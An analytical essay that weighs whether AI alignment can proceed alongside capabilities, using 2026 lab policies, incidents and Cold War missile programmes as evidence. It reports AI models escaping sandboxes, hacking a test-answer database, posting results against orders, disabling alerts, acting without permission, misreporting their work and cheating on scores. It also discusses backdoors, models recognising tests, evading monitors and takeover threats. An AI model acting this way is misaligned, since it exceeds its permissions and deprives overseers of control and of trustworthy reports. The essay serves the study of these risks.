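OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal group recommends which safeguards to require, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

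A program can therefore trigger one of these gates by succeeding. Schriever's test in Golden Ram was five successful launches in a row, which at least measured whether crews could launch the missile. Reaching the High threshold shows only that a model needs safeguards, and the company has to judge separately whether those safeguards work.

Other developers made similar commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research organization that tests AI models, lists among them promises to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. Such a promise allows development and safety work to overlap only as long as the safety work keeps up.

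In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version, 3.0, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge would have mattered most in a close race, because that is when a company would most want to skip a pause. Anthropic can still choose to wait. It later decided to delay pretraining new frontier models by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

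OpenAI still says it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, as its chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He also wrote that Astra, the company's most capable line of models, now had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that in August OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. Much of the document dated from 2023, so it probably needed revision, but OpenAI can change the safety requirements it has to meet.

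The law adds few constraints. Transformer reports that California's SB 53 was the only state frontier-AI law in effect as of July 2026. It requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but sets no minimum standard for doing so. From 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not of whether those plans are adequate.

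| Gate or rule | When it applies | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Before release | Sufficiently reduce the risks |
| OpenAI, Critical | During development as well | Have safeguards in place, whatever the release plans |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | When safeguards are inadequate | No promise to pause without a significant lead |
| California, SB 53 | Release and extensive internal use | Describe, review and report the risks |

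### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills. They broke into a database containing the test answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The models included an unreleased one and versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails.

The same week, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results publicly. The company withdrew the model from internal use, improved its safeguards and then began using it again. According to Transformer, the public learned of this at least ten weeks after it happened. Anthropic also found that its models had broken into real systems during tests. All of these incidents happened before release, so a gate that applied only at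 release would not have prevented them.

In August, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned RL run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons, the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack capability. OpenAI moved its research into more secure environments, which it said caused significant costs and delays. It also expanded its monitoring, which added an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had restarted the large run on 28 August and that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

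About three weeks after the restart, on 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of the sandboxes, and they succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI said it found no easy route out that agents could also hide from its monitors, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, this time without live internet access. It also built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

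How well the repairs worked is harder to judge. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told both groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but as of late October neither had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

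Separately, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, having planned to release it soon after GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that GPT-6.1 was worse than GPT-6 at telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI kept the underlying base model and planned to give it more RL training. This retrofit was fairly cheap because the company had not yet shipped the product.

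Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks later. OpenAI had tested it for misleading users and exceeding its permissions, the areas where GPT-6.1 had failed. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is good evidence that poor alignment results can stop a release, at least when the next version is only weeks away.

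In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) to examine its models during training and internal use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will see unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems. The same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

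In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. For example, Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm.

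Around the end of November, OpenAI proposed capability limits that all developers would share. Before crossing one, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. InfoCom reports that OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits.

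### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The method became a formal part of British nuclear regulation in 1965.

Suppose a developer makes a safety case for a training run, claiming that the model will not reach outside systems unnoticed. In tests, the sandbox stopped 99 percent of escape attempts, and monitors caught 95 percent of the rest. If those two defenses fail independently, one attempt in 2,000 goes unnoticed (0.01 × 0.05), or 10 in a run with 20,000 attempts. The developer would have to explain why that is acceptable, and why a trick that beats the sandbox wouldn't also get past the monitors. As with Atlas and Titan, a shared weakness would make the second defense much less useful.

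*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how the argument that a model is safe changes as models improve. A developer can argue that a weak model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but for a much more dangerous model it has to argue that the safeguards work or that the model won't use its capabilities to do harm. The second kind of argument draws on alignment techniques, and evidence for it is harder to get.

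On 28 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed preparing structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to foresee. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and that any of them could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. Developers would also track where they had used a misaligned model, for instance to grade other models, so they could undo the effects.

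If OpenAI follows these guidelines, it will have to produce some safety evidence before further training instead of alongside it. But OpenAI set the guidelines itself, and all the reviewers work for the company. Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement but probably not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

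Six months earlier, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, had criticized AI safety cases for concentrating on release. They write that an aerospace engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that passing the final tests is only part of the argument. In their view, AI researchers too often argue that a model is safe to release because testers couldn't find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin with development, continue until the developer retires the system, and cover choices such as whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

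OpenAI's proposal partly meets this criticism, because it applies to training. But writing a case for each training run could split the argument into separate cases for separate stages, which Feakins and colleagues object to because a decision in one stage affects the next. They also warn of "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision somebody has already made.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

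Some safety work needs capable models. For example, OpenAI's agents found flaws in the company's sandboxes that its engineers had missed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents did the alignment research.

The experiment covered ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and helping with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and tried again. The agents shared their results and could build on each other's code.

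A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Raising a model from 40 percent to 70 percent, for example, closed 30 of the 60 missing points, or half the gap. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53 percent but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore couldn't do well by fixing one test and neglecting the others. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

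For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers compared the agents with 28 people experienced in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The best agent method did better than the people's ideas on all seven failures for which people submitted any. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. But the comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test their ideas and revise them after seeing the scores. Each agent result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which probably scored well partly by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

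Most of the target models were also tiny by current standards, with about 2 to 7 billion weights. In an early trial on a much larger model, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, and the retrained version came close to the released model's alignment scores on the same ten failures. Two of the three authors were affiliated with Anthropic, which makes both models.

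The researchers detected cheating by the agents in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4 percent) and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a step that broke the rules. Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the code for rule-breaking, so the agents and their reviewer may have had the same blind spots.

The experiment worked because good tests for these failures already existed. Nobody has known answers to check against for harder questions, such as whether a model that behaves well in every test would still do so when it could do serious damage unobserved. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on such questions agents could produce convincing research with errors that neither they nor the people checking it would notice. The developer would then train the next model wrongly believing that it knew how to align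 that model.

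## Whether the missile record supports developing alignment alongside capabilities

When an Atlas missile exploded, its engineers could fix the problem in the next one. Much of the disagreement about when to do alignment work is about whether AI developers will always be able to try again after a failure. Some people want to develop alignment techniques alongside more capable models, as companies do now. Others want researchers to solve alignment first, or at least want companies to slow down until safety work catches up.

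### The case for overlap

The argument for doing both at once has four premises, some stronger than others.

Some failures appear only in capable systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or manage much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in defending the years of building, but the incidents of 2026 support him. A chatbot without tools can't break out of a sandbox, so researchers who had only such chatbots could not have observed that failure. This justifies building a model capable enough to show the failure, but not building a more capable one before anyone has fixed it.

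Researchers also have to test an alignment technique on the kind of system that needs it. The Saturn V's igniter lines survived their tests in air and then broke in a vacuum. In debate, one such alignment technique, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner, on the theory that the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, know of nobody who has built debate into a highly capable general model, so the case for it rests on theory and smaller trials.

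Better AI systems can help with safety research, as Chen and colleagues' agents did when they found training methods for known failures, but they also speed up capabilities research. Suppose alignment needs six more years of work and dangerous capabilities need four. If agents double the speed of both, alignment takes three years and dangerous capabilities take two, so alignment still finishes a year late. It finishes a year early if agents double the speed of alignment research alone. Help from better systems therefore supports developing alignment alongside capabilities only if developers put enough of the agents to work on safety.

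Finally, a company or country that waits may cede the lead to someone less careful. Amodei says that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian governments. American officials had a similar fear in the 1950s, and they were partly mistaken. The Soviet Union flew the first ICBM but put only a handful on alert. If the fear is right this time, waiting is dangerous, but developing alignment alongside capabilities could be dangerous too.

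### The case for solving alignment first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used rocketry as an analogy to argue for theoretical work on AI alignment in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018). The dialogue is set in a world where people have worked out aircraft and basic rocket propulsion by trial and error, but nobody has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso expects engineers to reach the Moon by building better craft and steering as they go. Beth, who works at a mathematics institute, replies that nobody knows, even in principle, where to point a rocket so that it gets there. Her colleagues are studying a simpler problem, how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling the Earth.

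MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* uses an earlier version of the rocket analogy, which separates alignment from getting off the ground safely and from choosing where to land. On this view, an AI company could have excellent sandboxes and admirable goals and still not know how to make a system pursue those goals.

The dialogue explains why engineers might need a theory, but not why they need it before the first launch. If a rocket misses the Moon, they can send another. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) made this point in *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*, just after a SpaceX rocket blew up, writing that the company would have to repair the launch pad and try again.

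Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the missing reason in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Adler's review of the book quotes their account of the central difficulty, the gap "between before and after". "Before" is the period when an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, and "after" begins once it can do both. Developers do all their testing and repair in the first period, and the results have to hold in the second. The book concludes that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*).

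The number of attempts greatly affects a program's chance of success. The first series of Atlas missiles succeeded in three of eight flights. At that rate, a program has a 98 percent chance of at least one success in eight attempts (1 − 0.625⁸), but only a 37.5 percent chance with a single attempt.

Alignment methods that work on weaker systems may also fail on stronger ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Dung and Mai point out that raters may want to reward only true statements but be unable to tell which are true once the model knows far more than they do. An AI's motives could also change as it becomes more capable. A commenter on *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI confident that it can take over has a reason to turn on its developers that a weaker one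 mostly lacks.

Critics of the book object mainly to its certainty. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the argument that it is more than 98 percent likely. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers less evidence than its title suggests. Collier finds in *More Was Possible* that the book leaves some of its premises unexplained.

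The most important disagreement is over how sharply a superintelligence would differ from the systems built before it. In a discussion of *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to its views, one reader asked what would happen if researchers had three years to work with systems of nearly human ability before anyone built a superintelligence. The reader thought this would make a takeover about a third as likely. It would give developers many attempts on systems quite similar to the dangerous one, though not on the dangerous one itself.

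Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on the first attempt, so a first attempt can succeed when engineers have rehearsed the parts of the mission well. But those rehearsals were useful partly because the Moon's gravity was the same for the landing as for the earlier flights around it. Engineers learn less from rehearsing with a weaker AI if the stronger one has new abilities and new reasons to use them.

The second premise for overlap also counts against solving alignment first, because researchers would have to recognize a solution without a capable system to test it on. Missile builders could have produced test missiles without ordering the operational force, and AI developers could train capable models for study without deploying them widely. The separation is harder to maintain in AI, because a company can make thousands of copies of a trained model at little cost, and because test models have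 escaped from their sandboxes.

### Slowing capabilities so that safety can keep up

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a middle course he calls pacing. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. AI's growing role in building its successors and the break-in at Hugging Face had persuaded him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

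Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for more careful operations, longer testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

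He can't know that a year or two would be enough. The closest missile precedent is the Army's three-month halt to Jupiter flights. The halt worked, but the Army already knew how to fix the faulty turbopump. Pacing is more likely to help with known faults, such as leaky sandboxes, than with deception that nobody has learned to detect.

Two months before Amodei's essay, about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), a CNN article, described the letter as urging the government to slow AI development, which is a stronger request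 than the signatories made. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks the letter's wording let people sign without agreeing that the time to slow down had come.

The signers disagreed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

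Governments have been less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026), but he still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

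In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He also thinks Anthropic makes other companies race by racing for the lead itself so that it can set an example.

Pacing resembles the slow early production of the Cook-Craigie plan, which the Air Force abandoned for its missiles because it believed it was in a race. AI companies also believe they are in a race, which is a good reason to doubt that they would keep to a voluntary limit for long.

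### Does the missile analogy hold?

The missile programs are useful evidence about overlap only where the conditions that made it workable also apply to AI.

The missile builders knew enough physics to calculate where a missile would land from its speed and direction, and large engines had flown before 1954. They lacked a good theory of steady burning, but von Braun's engineers got a stable F-1 engine by testing it with bombs. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since it shows that engineers can sometimes make up for a missing theory by testing. But testing one engine told them little about a much larger one, and AI developers have the same problem with every new model. Dung and Mai note that researchers don't understand well why models generalize as they do from training to new situations.

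A missile also had a fairly stable specification. It had to carry a certain weight a certain distance and land within a set margin of error. The Air Force changed those numbers for Atlas in 1954, but engineers could still measure a missile against the new ones. "Do what the developers intend" is much harder to measure, because people leave most of their intentions unstated. The agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages was, in a sense, following its instructions. The requirement also grows as models become more capable, so a method that keeps a chatbot polite may be useless for an agent that designs experiments.

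Most missile failures were visible, although the W47 warhead's corroded safety device was a serious exception. Some AI failures are visible and others are hidden. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) on models with a hidden "backdoor", which made them misbehave only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. Human feedback, training on examples of good behavior, and training against deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior did not reliably remove the backdoor, even when combined. A tester who didn't know the trigger could have mistaken such a model for a safe one.

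The consequences of failure also differ, because a misaligned agent can keep working competently toward the wrong goal, whereas a faulty missile usually blew up or missed and a dud warhead did nothing.

Repeated trials are much cheaper for AI models than for missiles. Atlas engineers could never make enough test flights to prove that a part was reliable enough. To show with 90 percent confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in a million tasks, a developer would need about 2.3 million tasks without misbehavior (ln 0.10 / ln 0.999999), which would take less than three days at a million tasks a day. However, the result applies only to tasks like those in the test. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, also points out that researchers can't ethically test to failure when a failure might be catastrophic. Developers therefore can't let a model seize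 the internet to find out whether it would, as Convair could lose missiles over the Atlantic to find their limits.

Unlike a missile, an AI model may be able to detect when it is being tested, and this can make a large number of tests much less informative than it seems. For example, a model might misbehave in one real task out of 1,000 but recognize 90 percent of tests and behave perfectly in those. If it recognized none of them, 1,000 tests would have a 63 percent chance of catching it. Because it recognizes 900 of them, only the other 100 can catch it, so the chance falls to about 10 percent, and it would be zero if the model recognized every test.

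Navaie goes further, saying that passing a test may itself be evidence of deception. Taken literally, this means that no test result could justify trusting a model, since failing would count against it too. A more practical response is to compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, as OpenAI has done, though a rare and disastrous act might not appear in either.

Most AI models are easier to repair after deployment than missiles were, as long as the developer runs them on its own computers. The developer loses this advantage if it publishes the weights or somebody steals them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that it would also lose the advantage if a model could stop its developers from changing it. Current models have broken rules and escaped from sandboxes, but OpenAI was still able to withdraw and retrain them. The argument for developing alignment alongside capabilities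 depends heavily on developers keeping that ability.

Independent testing has been weak in both missile programs and AI. The Air Force withheld its internal reviews from GAO, and outside inquiries came mostly after explosions. AI companies have also mostly reported on themselves. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside groups. Both arrangements are too new to show whether the evaluators will get bad news published.

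The missile record offers fairly good support for developing alignment alongside capabilities when testers can see the faults and developers can still repair them, as is true of many faults in present AI models. It offers little support when a system can hide its faults or resist repair, because no missile could do either.

### Would alignment techniques fail together?

AI developers hope to make up for flaws in individual alignment techniques by using several at once, much as the Air Force backed up Atlas with Titan. But Atlas and Titan had some weaknesses in common, and Dung and Mai examine how much the same is true of seven alignment techniques.

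Three of the seven techniques are closely related. The first is human feedback, and the second is a version of it in which another model does the rating by following written rules. The third is weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. The fourth is debate. The fifth, representation engineering, finds and alters patterns inside a model that are linked to traits such as honesty. In the sixth, iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker models and then trains a stronger one on their combined work. The seventh, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

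Dung and Mai then judged which of seven general conditions could defeat each technique.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Alignment training carries over badly to new situations | 6 |
| Capabilities jump suddenly or become extreme | 4, perhaps 5 |
| The model learns to deceive early in training | 4 |
| Training on one narrow bad task makes the model misbehave widely | 4 |
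| Judging a piece of work is hardly easier than doing it | 4 |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3, perhaps 4 |
| Developers won't accept the technique's cost in money or performance | 2, perhaps 3 |

These counts come from their summary table. Their written discussion is gloomier, and adds deception and collusion to the dangers for iterated amplification.

The three related techniques are cheap to adopt, but five of the seven conditions could defeat all three. A developer that combined them would have less protection than the number of techniques suggests. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair because their weaknesses are mostly different. Debate might expose a deceptive model, while representation engineering doesn't depend on a person being able to judge the answer. However, bad generalization threatens both. Training a model to remove the internal signs of dishonesty,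 for example, might teach it to hide them better. (Dung and Mai leave out this shared weakness when they recommend the pair, although it is in their table.)

They also give an example in which ten techniques each have a 10 percent chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the techniques always fail together.

As with the missiles, a small shared risk removes most of the benefit of combining techniques. If a single cause has a 1 percent chance of making every technique fail, the chance that all ten fail is at least 1 percent, or 100 million times higher than if their failures were fully independent.

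A developer should sometimes choose a less reliable second technique if it fails for different reasons than the first. If the first technique fails 10 percent of the time, adding one that fails in the same cases leaves the chance that both fail at 10 percent, while adding one that fails 30 percent of the time, but independently, cuts it to 3 percent.

The table can't give the real percentages because it counts conditions without weighting them by likelihood, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. Some techniques may not combine at all. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, but most developers now add much of the alignment after pretraining. Still, the overlap among the cheapest techniques is a strong reason to fund research on the others while that research is inexpensive. Nelson recommended running designs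 in parallel at the same stage.

### What would count as evidence?

A single success can prove a capability, such as solving a hard mathematical problem. But an alignment claim is about what a model won't do, and no number of good results can prove that. Navaie therefore thinks researchers can learn more from the 0.1 percent of cases in which a model failed than from its score of 99.9 percent. An average safety score can hide a rare disaster, just as the Air Force's more generous reliability figures hid partial failures by counting them as successes.

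Navaie's main principle is that a claim should have stronger evidence behind it when a failure would be worse or harder to reverse. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie does not propose that number for AI, because nobody has the accident statistics or the settled list of failures needed to calculate a failure rate. A company could still apply the principle by asking for more evidence before giving an agent control of its servers than before letting it draft emails.

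Published research falls short of this standard. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed remaining risks or limitations in some depth, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. This was a small pilot that Navaie graded alone. Even so, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of such papers with an independent check has an upper limit below 28 percent.

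Navaie also proposes a code of eight principles for making safety claims easier to check, but says that following it would not certify any system as safe. Even perfect documentation can't cover every situation a general-purpose model might encounter.

### Which practices transfer

The practices that transfer best helped engineers find faults and keep track of changes.

| Missile practice | Use in AI | How well it transfers |
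|---|---|---|
| Setting off bombs in an engine to see whether it recovers | Trying hard to make a model misbehave before release | Well, within limits that keep the test safe |
| Configuration control | Recording changes to training and sandboxes, and which models helped to build which | Well |
| Stopping Jupiter flights to fix the turbopump | Pausing training until a known fault is fixed | Well, if others can check the repair |
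| Picking Polaris submarines at random for test launches | Checking models during ordinary use | Well, since a model is less likely to recognize the test |
| Freezing the Atlas nose cone design after the first re-entry flights | Publishing weights only after the most relevant tests | Well, because nobody can recall published weights |
| Fielding the shorter-range Polaris first | Starting a model with few tools and permissions | Partly, since a capable model may get around the limits |
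| Backup development | Funding several alignment techniques | Partly, because many share weaknesses |

All-up testing transfers poorly to AI. It suited the Saturn V because of heavy ground testing, which the Soviet N1 lacked, and because NASA could accept losing an uncrewed rocket. The AI equivalent would be giving a new model all its tools and access on the first day. That is tolerable only while the developer could accept the consequences of the worst thing the model could do.

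The Air Force could buy extra missiles to make up for those that would fail to arrive. Running more copies of an AI model doesn't make up for misalignment in the same way, because the copies share the same weights and so tend to share the same faults. A thousand copies of a misaligned agent can also do more damage than one.

Fielding an unreliable system and repairing it later is the practice that transfers least to AI. An Atlas missile that might not have worked could still deter an attack while standing on its pad, and the Air Force had time to improve it. An AI agent has to run to be useful, so its faults can do harm from the first day, possibly before anyone knows about them.
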